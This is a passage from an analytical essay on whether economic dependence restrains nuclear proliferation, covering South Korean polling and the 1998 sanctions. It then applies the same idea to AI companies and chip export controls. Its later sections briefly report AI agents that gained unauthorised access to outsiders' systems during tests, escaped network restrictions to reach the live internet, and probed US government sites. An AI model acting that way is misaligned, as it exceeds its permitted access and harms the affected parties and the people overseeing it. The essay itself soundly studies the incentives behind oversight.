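Solingen and Malnight recommend Bayesian models, which begin with a stated estimate, perhaps drawn from case studies, and revise it as data come in. These models would at least show how uncertain the results are. But with only about a dozen programme starts, scholars who began with very different estimates would probably still disagree at the end. The most convincing test would be to score today's governments and see which ones later seek nuclear weapons, but new programmes have become so rare that this could take decades.

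## Whether the economic penalty is large and believable

The coalition and outside-pressure explanations both require governments to expect large losses of trade and finance if they seek nuclear weapons. The expected loss depends on how likely sanctions are, how long they would last and how harsh they would be. For example, exporters might lose 10 per cent of their sales in each year of sanctions. If they are certain that sanctions would come and last five years, they expect to lose half a year's sales. If they see only an even chance of sanctions lasting one year, they expect to lose a twentieth of a year's sales. The expected loss, and with it their reason to oppose a bomb, is then ten times smaller, even though the sanctions would be just as harsh while they lasted.

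Governments have little evidence for guessing what the economic penalty would be, because few countries with much trade to lose have openly tested a bomb. The clearest precedents are the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998.

### The sanctions of 1998

The United States applied the Glenn Amendment to India on 13 May 1998 and to Pakistan about two weeks later. It ended most aid and arms sales, stopped government-backed export credit, barred American banks from lending to either government and opposed World Bank loans for anything but basic needs. Japan, India's largest donor, suspended new loans. Russia and France imposed no sanctions.

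India lost little. Foreign direct investment fell by about a third in the next financial year, but the Asian financial crisis was also frightening investors. Output still grew by about 6 per cent. In August the State Bank of India raised 4.2 billion dollars by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, which made up for many of the postponed loans.

Pakistan suffered more because it had heavy foreign debts and little more than a billion dollars in reserves. When it tested nuclear weapons, the government froze foreign-currency bank accounts to keep the money in the country, which damaged savers' trust in the banks. By November, reserves had fallen to roughly 400 million dollars, enough for about two weeks of imports, and the country was close to default.

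The sanctions began to weaken almost at once. In July 1998 Congress exempted credit for farm exports, because American wheat growers stood to lose sales to Pakistan. In October it allowed the president to waive most of the other penalties. Clinton began to do so in November, about six months after the sanctions were imposed, and also stopped opposing IMF help for Pakistan. The remaining test-related sanctions on both countries lasted a little over three years, until President George W. Bush lifted them on 22 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan.

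Neither country exported a large share of its output, so their experience is weak evidence of what sanctions would do to a country that depends on exports. It is better evidence of how long such penalties last when the sanctioning governments want something else from the target.

### The exemption for India in 2008

In 2005 Bush agreed to sell nuclear technology to India, although India had never joined the NPT. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India put its civilian reactors under inspection, kept its military ones outside and promised to continue its pause in testing. Ten years after its 1998 tests, India could buy reactors and uranium abroad while keeping its weapons.

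Other governments could conclude from India's case that a new nuclear state is eventually forgiven, although India was a large market and a possible counterweight to China, and had broken no treaty by testing. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. Its record was much worse, since Khan's network had sold enrichment technology to several countries. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, adds that China still supports Pakistan's nuclear power programme in breach of the suppliers' rules. He thinks the rules survived probably because these exceptions mainly concerned countries outside the NPT.

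South Korea, like India, is useful to Washington. But unlike India, it would have to leave or violate the NPT to build nuclear weapons, and it would have more to lose. Nuclear power supplies about 30 per cent of its electricity, and its reactors run on imported uranium. Dalton points out that South Korea also wants to sell more reactors abroad, so restrictions on nuclear trade would hurt both its power supply and its exports.

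### What South Koreans would pay for a bomb

The Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in February and found that a record 80 per cent of South Koreans supported a national nuclear weapon. Gallup Korea found lower support in a late August survey of 1,001 adults, with 65 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Even among supporters of the governing Democratic Party, 60 per cent were in favour.

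Support has long been high. *Eyes Wide Open* (Cha 2024) collected 55 public polls taken between 2010 and 2023. Average support was 59 per cent before North Korea's sixth nuclear test, in September 2017, and 61 per cent afterwards. Many of these polls consisted of a single question that mentioned no costs.

Some pollsters do mention the possible harms of building nuclear weapons. Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament* describes a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, a state research body, which asked people whether they would still want the bomb if it led to any of six crises, including sanctions and environmental destruction. Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* reports a Seoul National University survey that asked people to imagine losing 25 per cent of their income for different lengths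 of time. Lee's *South Korean Cost Sensitivity and Support for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment that gave groups different scenarios, some with economic losses from sanctions and some with deaths from a preventive attack.

| Survey | Date and sample | Support without costs | Support with costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asan Institute | February 2026, 1,000 people | 80 per cent | 63 per cent with sanctions; 52.2 per cent if American troops leave |
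| Korea Institute for National Unification | 2023, about 1,000 people, face to face | 60.2 per cent | 36 to 37 per cent with sanctions or other crises |
| Seoul National University | 2024, 1,785 people | — | 57.8 per cent if the loss lasts six months; 53.3 per cent if four years; 37 per cent if permanent |
| Lee | December 2020, survey experiment | 73.4 per cent | 48.3 per cent with economic losses; 54 per cent with deaths; 43.8 per cent with both |

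Only mentioning sanctions reduces support for nuclear weapons less than describing the economic damage does. A mention reduced support by 17 points in the 2026 Asan poll, and Asia Business Daily's *64% of Citizens Support 'Independent Nuclear Development'* reports a drop of about ten points in Asan's November 2022 survey. Lee's economic scenario reduced support by 25 points. Many people who tell pollsters that they want a bomb have probably not thought much about the economic consequences.

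The Seoul National University figures also suggest why the precedent of 1998 matters. A majority of South Koreans would accept a 25 per cent loss of income for as long as four years, which is longer than the sanctions on India and Pakistan lasted. Only 37 per cent would still want a bomb if they expected sanctions never to end. The threat of sanctions might therefore not turn most South Koreans against a bomb if they expected Washington to relent as quickly as it did with India and Pakistan.

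The alliance seems to matter to the public even more than sanctions do. In the Asan poll, the prospect of American troops leaving reduced support for a bomb by 28 points, compared with 17 for the prospect of sanctions. APLN (2024), a research network on security in the Asia-Pacific, treats both American protection and economic harm as restraints on public support for a bomb.

But reassurance from Washington does not reliably reduce support for a national bomb. In a survey series that Korea Daily cites, support fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent in 2023, after Washington and Seoul announced closer nuclear consultation, then rose to 71.4 per cent in 2024. In the 2026 Asan poll, the share who trusted the United States to use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose ten points to 59 per cent, and support for a national bomb also rose.

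According to CSIS's *Why Young South Koreans Are Cooling on the Bomb*, younger people, who grew up in a globally integrated economy, are more likely to see nuclear weapons as optional and perhaps counterproductive. This fits Solingen's argument, but they also grew up when the South was already much stronger than the North in most other ways, so they may simply feel safer than their grandparents did.

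### How large the loss might be

The surveys use very different guesses about the economic damage. Lee based his economic scenario on the 1997 financial crisis, after which the government spent about 25 billion dollars on supplementary budgets, less than 2 per cent of South Korea's present annual output. The Seoul National University researchers based their figure of 25 per cent of personal income on Pakistan's case. This is a pessimistic reading of that case, because Pakistan's output kept growing slowly after its nuclear tests.

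Neither figure is a forecast, which would have to assume which countries would join the sanctions, whether they would cut off reactor fuel and how long they would keep the sanctions in place. Lee's figure is probably too low even as a measure of the 1997 crisis, because output fell by about 5 per cent in 1998 despite the extra spending.

Sanctions are only part of the economic cost. Dalton argues that a country would still need strong conventional forces, since nuclear weapons do little to deter small attacks. He quotes Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, who told Europeans in January 2026 that defending themselves without the United States would take 10 per cent of national output instead of 5. Rutte wanted to discourage them from trying, so he had reason to choose a high number. But a country would have to pay for these forces even if nobody punished it for acquiring nuclear weapons.

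### Elites, the government and business

South Korean elites are much less likely than the public to support acquiring nuclear weapons. Between January and March 2024, Cha sent an online survey to 1,094 academics, think-tank experts, legislators, business leaders and officials, and 175 answered. Only 34 per cent of them thought South Korea should acquire nuclear weapons. Asked for their main reason, 43 per cent of the opponents chose sanctions and the loss of international reputation. Fewer chose damage to the alliance or a Korean arms race.

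This is some of the best evidence that an expected penalty restrains people with influence. However, more than half of those who did not support a bomb said they would change their minds if the United States turned to an "America First" policy and talked of withdrawing its troops, which would raise total support to about two-thirds. Sanctions would be no lighter in that case, so for many of these people the economic penalty is decisive only while they feel protected. Park Chung-hee's decisions followed a similar pattern.

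Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 allowed a partial check of these answers. Cha and Kristi Govella ran another survey, which ended that October. The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the South Korean respondents opposed a bomb or were unsure, compared with 66 per cent in 2024. The predicted surge in support had not come. However, Trump had not withdrawn the troops, and the second survey may have reached different people.

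Both surveys grouped business executives with scholars and officials, and almost four-fifths of the 2024 respondents had doctorates, so the totals do not measure exporters' views. Solingen would expect exporters to lobby against a bomb if the government moved towards one. The government says it has no such plan, so they have little reason to raise the subject in public.

President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that South Korea could acquire its own nuclear weapons, the first such public remark by a South Korean head of state. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, wants a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026) reports that South Korean authorities have repeatedly given the threat of sanctions as their reason for not building a bomb. Officials may prefer that reason because it offends neither Washington nor a public that wants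 nuclear weapons.

Lee's government is nevertheless acquiring more of the necessary technology. In May 2026 it announced a plan for at least three conventionally armed submarines powered by low-enriched uranium, with the first to enter service in the late 2030s. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* reports that Seoul is also negotiating with Washington over enriching uranium for them, a goal once held mainly by conservatives. This looks like hedging, and so far it has brought no penalty.

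### Japan's debate

Japan's public and elites agree with each other more than South Korea's do. According to The Star, roughly four in five Japanese people do not favour a national bomb, and nearly 80 per cent of the elites in the 2025 survey were opposed or unsure. The few elite supporters worried most about whether the United States would stay committed.

The debate has nonetheless revived. Kurlantzick, in *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy*, links it to the energy shortages that followed the Iran war and to the Trump administration's shift away from its Asian allies. According to the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies' *Professor Kristi Govella publishes new article*, Cha and Govella argue in *Foreign Affairs* that Japan and South Korea's restraint depends on what each expects the other to do. In their survey, the prospect of a neighbour's bomb had a potentially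 greater effect than a cut in American troops. If South Korea built a bomb and suffered only a small economic penalty, Japanese leaders would therefore have a new reason to want one and less fear of the penalty.

### Whether American threats still work

Anderson and colleagues argue that American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons is becoming less effective because American power, agreement between Democrats and Republicans, and the country's legitimacy abroad are all weakening. By their figures, China's share of world output rose from 3.2 per cent in 1990 to 19 per cent in 2021, while the American share fell from 20 to 16 per cent. Party divisions matter because a government that gives up the option of building nuclear weapons wants to know that the next American president will keep the bargain.

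Iran is their best example of the first problem. By 2022 it was selling more oil to China than in 2017, before the United States renewed its sanctions. They also think Washington now has to offer more in return for restraint. In April 2023 it promised South Korea closer nuclear consultation and more visible American forces, and in exchange Yoon merely reaffirmed his country's decades-old treaty promise.

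The argument about Chinese power applies better to Iran than to South Korea. China can soften sanctions on countries whose nuclear programmes it is willing to tolerate, but it would be among the first to punish South Korea for building a bomb. Dalton recalls that China froze tourism to South Korea and targeted some of its companies in an earlier dispute, and that it cut off Japan's supply of critical minerals. Both economies suffered significant damage over matters that probably threatened China far less than a new nuclear state would. If American leverage declines while Chinese leverage grows, an exporter in Seoul may face as large a penalty as before. This supports Solingen's explanation more than Miller's, because the exporters in her account fear losing any important customer.

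Dalton accepts that the United States could once coerce its allies by threatening to withdraw protection or impose sanctions. He thinks this power has weakened, partly because allies who already doubt American protection have probably taken its loss into account. If one of them sought a bomb, Washington would have to choose between tolerating it and imposing the sanctions that US law requires. To tolerate it, a president could waive some sanctions and veto others in the UN Security Council, much as earlier presidents overlooked Pakistan's programme in the 1980s.

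American voters might not insist on punishment either. In an August 2026 poll of 1,207 American adults by the Korea Economic Institute and YouGov, 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb, according to The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026). But people who oppose a bomb may not want to sanction an ally that builds one. In one experiment, Kim and Huffmon (2025), in *Costs of Extended Deterrence and US Public Support for South Korea's Nuclearization*, found that Americans who learned about higher costs of protecting South Korea became more favourable to its having nuclear weapons, but did not change their views on responses such as cutting economic ties.

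### Tariffs and divided supply chains

A good reputation is worth less to an exporter if it no longer guarantees access to markets. Suppose a country that avoids nuclear weapons pays no tariff on its exports to the United States, and one that seeks them pays 25 per cent. Restraint then saves exporters 25 percentage points. If Washington charges even countries that avoid nuclear weapons 15 per cent, as it did with most South Korean and Japanese goods in 2025, restraint saves only 10 points. In the extreme case of South Africa under apartheid, restraint would have saved almost nothing.

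Tariffs could also make the remaining threat more believable. By putting tariffs on its closest allies at some cost to its own consumers, the US government has shown that it will accept economic losses at home, whereas in 1998 Congress relaxed sanctions as soon as they hurt American farmers. Washington may still not accept such losses to punish a nuclear programme. Korea Economic Institute's *Public Opinion and the Future of US-Korea-Japan Trilateral Cooperation* reports that 45 per cent of Americans oppose the tariffs on allies, so political support for punishing friends is uncertain.

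If supply chains divide, so that China and the United States each trade mainly with their own partners, a country in one group will depend more on that group's leader, who can then threaten it more effectively. But a country that both sides want as a partner can play them off against each other, as India did with reactor suppliers in the 1950s. South Korea sells a great deal to both, and both would object to its building a bomb. However, its firms make more than half of the world's memory chips, so a full trade embargo would seriously harm the countries that imposed it. They would probably look for narrower measures, such as stopping reactor fuel or loans.

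### Punishing a government without ruining its opponents

Sanctions may also change who holds power in the target country. Solingen advises governments to reward the groups that gain from an open economy and to deprive inward-looking rulers of the means to concentrate power. She also advises governments to treat oil-rich and oil-poor targets differently and to make use of democracy where it exists. She warns that broad sanctions, blockades, exclusion from international institutions and military attacks can help uncompromising leaders unite the nation behind them.

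Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official who reviewed *Nuclear Logics*, found most of this sensible but objected to sparing the opposition. According to Solingen, he thinks people who favour an open economy must also suffer the isolation when their leaders break nuclear commitments. She replies that this could be a mistake as a general rule, because isolation may strengthen the leaders who want the bomb and destroy the groups that oppose it.

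Ford has the better argument before a programme starts. Solingen's theory depends on exporters and bankers opposing a bomb because they expect to lose by it, and they have much less reason to object if they know that foreign governments will spare them. Once the government has defied the threat of sanctions, Solingen has the better argument, because sanctions that bankrupt exporters remove the people most likely to demand a change of policy. But if exporters foresee that the sanctions will be lifted for their sake, the threat will not worry them much.

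Iraq is the clearest case of sanctions helping a ruler control his country. During the 1990s most Iraqi families depended on food rations from the state, while people close to the regime profited from smuggling. Independent merchants and the salaried middle class lost much of what they had. In Iran, sanctions preceded the election of a president who wanted to reopen the economy, but they returned after he had made nuclear concessions, which discredited him. The difference suggests that sanctions help liberalizers who can offer voters a believable way to end them.

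Escribà-Folch and Wright's finding about personal dictators complicates Solingen's advice. It implies that cutting off a ruler's foreign income can work even without a strong liberal opposition, though it is less likely to work against a ruling party or an army. Even if the ruler falls, exporters may not replace him.

Lee suggests that anger at foreign punishment may explain why many South Koreans still wanted a bomb after reading about its costs. He did not vary that anger separately from the costs, so his experiment cannot establish how strong the anger is. India's 1998 nuclear tests were hugely popular despite sanctions, which is consistent with his suggestion.

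Rewards may also encourage allies to talk about building nuclear weapons. Dalton notes that people used to dismiss such talk as bargaining for more protection. South Korea got closer consultation a few months after Yoon spoke of a national bomb, and American backing for its submarines in 2025. Solingen would recommend rewarding a country like South Korea, which depends on trade and stayed in the NPT, but other allies may have learned from these rewards that talking about a bomb is a good way to get Washington's attention.

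## Whether AI developers that depend on world markets face similar pressures

Companies that build advanced AI depend on outsiders at least as much as a South Korean shipbuilder does. They need customers, investors, computing power from cloud providers and the tolerance of regulators. States that want an AI industry need capital and chips, and the best chips come mostly from American companies, especially Nvidia. If dependence on world markets makes governments cautious about nuclear weapons, it might also make states and companies cautious about AI.

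Several authors have compared AI with nuclear technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and IAEA inspections as one of the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject that model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Eoin McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, thinks that some parallels are useful and others irrelevant, and that the debate is sometimes too narrow or selective. These works are about treaties and arms control, and none applies Solingen's coalition theory. The comparison below therefore extrapolates from her work on nuclear weapons, with a few recent examples as illustration.

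The theory applies less directly to companies than to states. Solingen describes state leaders who depend on a ruling coalition, whereas a company's managers depend on owners and customers, who can take their money elsewhere. Restraint also takes different forms. A state might accept limits on whom it works with or what it does with its chips, while a company might delay a model, restrict it or keep it off the market.

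### What the Emirates gave up for American chips

G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, used to buy equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei and own shares in Chinese technology companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the president. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to the Emirates. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. It soon sold its Chinese shares too. In April 2024 Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42, and the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

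G42 gave up Chinese partners to get chips, much as the Emirates gave up enrichment to get reactors in their 2009 nuclear agreement. The nuclear agreement kept the Emirates away from the technology closest to a bomb, but Washington wants G42 to build large data centres, as long as they run on American chips and China stays out. These conditions don't limit how capable an AI system can be, so an Emirati company could meet them all and still train a dangerous model.

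The order of events fits the outside-pressure explanation better than Solingen's. G42 announced its change of course less than two months after the new licence rule. Emirati exporters or bankers may have wanted the change too, but it would be hard to tell because the ruling family runs both the company and the state.

In July 2026 the United States relaxed its export controls so that the Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need licences for AI chips (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The US Commerce Department justified this by citing the Emirates' help against Iran, including during the 2026 war, and their trade and investment. No other Arab state has this export status (Ata 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). As a condition, G42 must become American within nine months (Mattone 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati,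 nonostante il rischio cinese*). Critics fear that it could still rent computing power to China. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, whose company benefits from the change, calls some of the commentary inaccurate and argues that the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The same rule offers favourable treatment to MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a 2 billion dollar investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the commerce secretary to testify about the decision.

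If the United States grants access to chips in return for investment or help in a war, the United Arab Emirates has little reason to expect a penalty for careless AI development. Similarly, the United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

### Chip controls and self-reliance in China

Solingen warns that broad sanctions can strengthen inward-looking leaders by ruining the people who trade with foreigners. American chip controls may have had a similar effect in China. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. Chinese internet companies wanted Nvidia's chips, while Chinese chipmakers, and officials who favoured self-reliance, wanted those companies to buy Chinese ones.

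Some evidence suggests that the controls helped the second group, the advocates of self-reliance. In May 2024 China set up its third state fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about 47 billion dollars), roughly as much as the first two funds combined. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, and in July it said that sales could resume. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. By then, advocates of self-reliance had enough influence to get a foreign chip rejected even when it was available. This supports the view of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the controls had failed, although he had a commercial interest in selling chips to China. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from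 95 to 50 per cent in four years.

However, Chinese leaders had chosen self-reliance long before 2022. They founded the first chip fund in 2014 and a year later announced Made in China 2025, a plan to produce far more advanced technology at home. American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 showed that foreign supplies could stop. Chinese AI developers also continued to want American chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Smugglers found plenty of buyers for banned Nvidia chips, so Chinese chips cannot have been a full substitute.

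The controls therefore probably strengthened China's existing policy of self-reliance in chips. They also weakened the best argument against that policy, because an executive who relies on Nvidia cannot promise that the next shipment will arrive. Iran's reformers lost influence for a similar reason when the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement. But China kept exporting on an enormous scale, so its pursuit of self-reliance in chips did not give it an inward-looking coalition in Solingen's sense.

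The controls may have slowed Chinese AI enough to outweigh their drawbacks. But if the U.S. government ever wants China to accept limits on AI, it will have less to withhold from a country that makes its own chips.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Companies that do this have to list anything that could hurt investors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list is 69,800 words long and Meta's is 15,600.

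*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that an accident with any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. It also reports that Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue through a few customers and distributors, so losing one big customer could hurt it. Its managers therefore have a commercial reason to prevent accidents even before any government threatens them, much as Solingen's exporters have a reason to oppose a bomb. Anthropic also emphasises safety to attract business customers, so caution may win it some sales.

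An IPO filing is weak evidence of how a company behaves, because its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers dangers to investors at length but barely mentions dangers to the public. Harm to the public hurts investors only if someone makes the company pay for it or if customers leave.

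The industry's shared reputation also gives each company too little reason to be careful. Suppose an accident at any one of six companies would cost each of them $10 billion in sales. The industry would lose $60 billion, but a company that considers only its own sales will spend on safety as if the total loss were $10 billion.

Anthropic's response to its own accidents is better evidence. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. It then moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. A company that feared only its victims' complaints would have kept quiet. Anthropic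 may have expected a worse scandal if the news came out later, but that would also be a response to anticipated market pressure.

### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to search a stored copy of the web. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) describes how the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, and on 25 September it announced that it had also paused the training and testing of all its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face.

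Outside pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. The company had less to fear from the White House, since Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI gave a technical reason for the pause. Its case for training the model safely had depended on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, which had proved false. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, had cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's own threshold for critical cybersecurity risk. These reasons do not mention customers or investors, but they do not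 rule out commercial motives. A company would probably rather present a pause as a safety measure than as a way to protect its reputation.

The pause is also a poor test of what OpenAI would give up for safety. It affected only internal development, while ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers kept running, according to 北京商报. But Condon reports that OpenAI left the length of the pause open and promised to resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

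Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before approving a launch, any AI company's board should work out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, computing bills and promises to customers. A company that could not survive such a delay is unlikely to order one, even if its safety policy requires it.

### The White House audits

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates for safety promises they made to the White House in September. By the end of December, each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors before settling all the standards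 the auditors will presumably apply.

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the agreement is voluntary and carries no penalty for missing a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as "nonbinding". The companies also hire the auditors themselves, whereas a state under safeguards must admit inspectors from an international agency that can report it to the UN Security Council.

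The request came from a government, so the audits look more like a response to outside pressure than like Solingen's mechanism. But South Korea gave up its French plant when it stood to lose a reactor loan, and the AI companies face no loss of that kind. They may hope that voluntary audits will prevent a stricter law. If so, they are responding to the possibility of a mild future penalty.

### Why AI companies are unlike exporters

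A shipbuilder in Busan earns nothing from a South Korean bomb, so even a small chance of losing foreign customers gives it a reason to oppose one. An AI company is in a different position, because caution would require it to hold back the product it sells.

Suppose a shipbuilder and an AI company each face a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 per cent of their sales, an expected loss of 1 per cent. The shipbuilder would gain nothing from the bomb to offset that loss, so it opposes the bomb. The AI company expects a more capable model to raise its sales by 30 per cent, so it goes ahead. It would still gain on balance even if the 20 per cent loss were certain.

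Spending commitments push in the same direction. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at 750 billion dollars, some of which it must pay regardless of demand for its products. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts them at roughly 800 billion. The lower figure is about eleven years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in 16.8 billion dollars. Anthropic needs rapid growth to meet these commitments. It acknowledges that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that their abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of its research, and that it will not slow down alone.

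Competition widens the difference between AI developers and exporters. Hyundai does not lose orders when another country builds a bomb, but an AI company that pauses may lose customers to a competitor that continues. According to the newsletter Memorandum, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a firm commitment to pause. Its new policy requires a pause only if Anthropic leads the field and the risk is catastrophic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that stopping alone while less careful companies continued would not make the world safer. He may be right, but every competitor can make the same argument. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, conclude more generally that governance below the state level is not enough when the rewards for harmful conduct outweigh the disapproval it attracts.

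Anthropic's managers have unusual freedom to forgo profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to balance its shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders who wanted a faster launch could not easily force one. But the company must still pay for computing, and the founders themselves may think that staying ahead is the safest course.

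### No agreed line, and penalties for caution

The economic penalty for seeking nuclear weapons depends partly on there being a rule against it. Some nuclear activities, such as enrichment under inspection, are ambiguous, but everyone knows what the NPT is meant to prevent. No treaty forbids a particular level of AI capability or penalizes reaching it. Customers and investors can punish a company after an accident, but before then they have no agreed way to tell a reckless company from a successful one.

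Governments may punish caution. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let them be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. It also warns that its views on safety could bring "political backlash", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

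Since the 1970s, American pressure on states such as South Korea and Taiwan has mostly favoured nuclear restraint. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, a company faced a penalty for limiting the use of its product. A company that depends heavily on government contracts may therefore accept military uses it would otherwise refuse.

Developers that release their models' weights are harder to pressure in either direction. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, but people could still download the weights, and American cloud companies soon offered the model. Regulators can fine a developer or ban its app, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Customers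 who run their own copies may not be paying the developer anything, so they cannot threaten to stop. These developers still face some pressure because many also sell hosted services, and they need chips and investors.

### What market pressure restrains and what it encourages

Market pressure is most likely to prevent harm that customers can see and trace to one company, such as a leak of their data or an agent that breaks into their systems. It can also keep companies from breaking the rules that govern access to a market, as when G42 gave up its Chinese partners to keep its supply of chips.

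Market pressure is weaker against dangers that arise while a company trains or uses a model internally, because outsiders may never learn of them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, but nobody knows how many others have gone unreported. Market pressure is also weak against the largest disasters. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The owners of a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so the risk of causing $5 trillion in damage gives them no more financial reason for care than an equal risk of causing $500 billion.

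The same pressure probably encourages companies to race. Customers favor the most capable model, companies must grow to meet their computing contracts, and a company that waits may lose its place. McNamara describes a similar fear among leaders of great powers that a country that falls behind in AI will soon lose its standing. For a state whose leaders believe this, the security explanation of why states seek the bomb fits the pursuit of AI better than Solingen's theory does.

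The best evidence on companies would come from a choice that lost a developer money. If a developer kept a finished and profitable model off the market for months while a rival sold a similar one, its restraint would be hard to explain by sales alone. Records of the decision would then show whether sales staff and major customers asked for the delay, as an extension of Solingen's theory would predict, or mainly safety researchers and regulators. Researchers could also compare developers with similar models but different sources of money. If developers that earn their money from cautious businesses test more thoroughly than those that are funded by a parent company's profits, customers are probably part of the reason.

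In the Emirates, it would help to know whether Washington ever withholds chips because an AI system is unsafe, and whether G42 turns down profitable Chinese business that American rules allow. It would also help to know which chips Chinese buyers choose when both governments let them choose freely between Nvidia and domestic suppliers. If they return to Nvidia, the controls and official pressure were probably sustaining demand for domestic chips. If they stay with Chinese suppliers, self-reliance has gained supporters who would remain after the controls ended.
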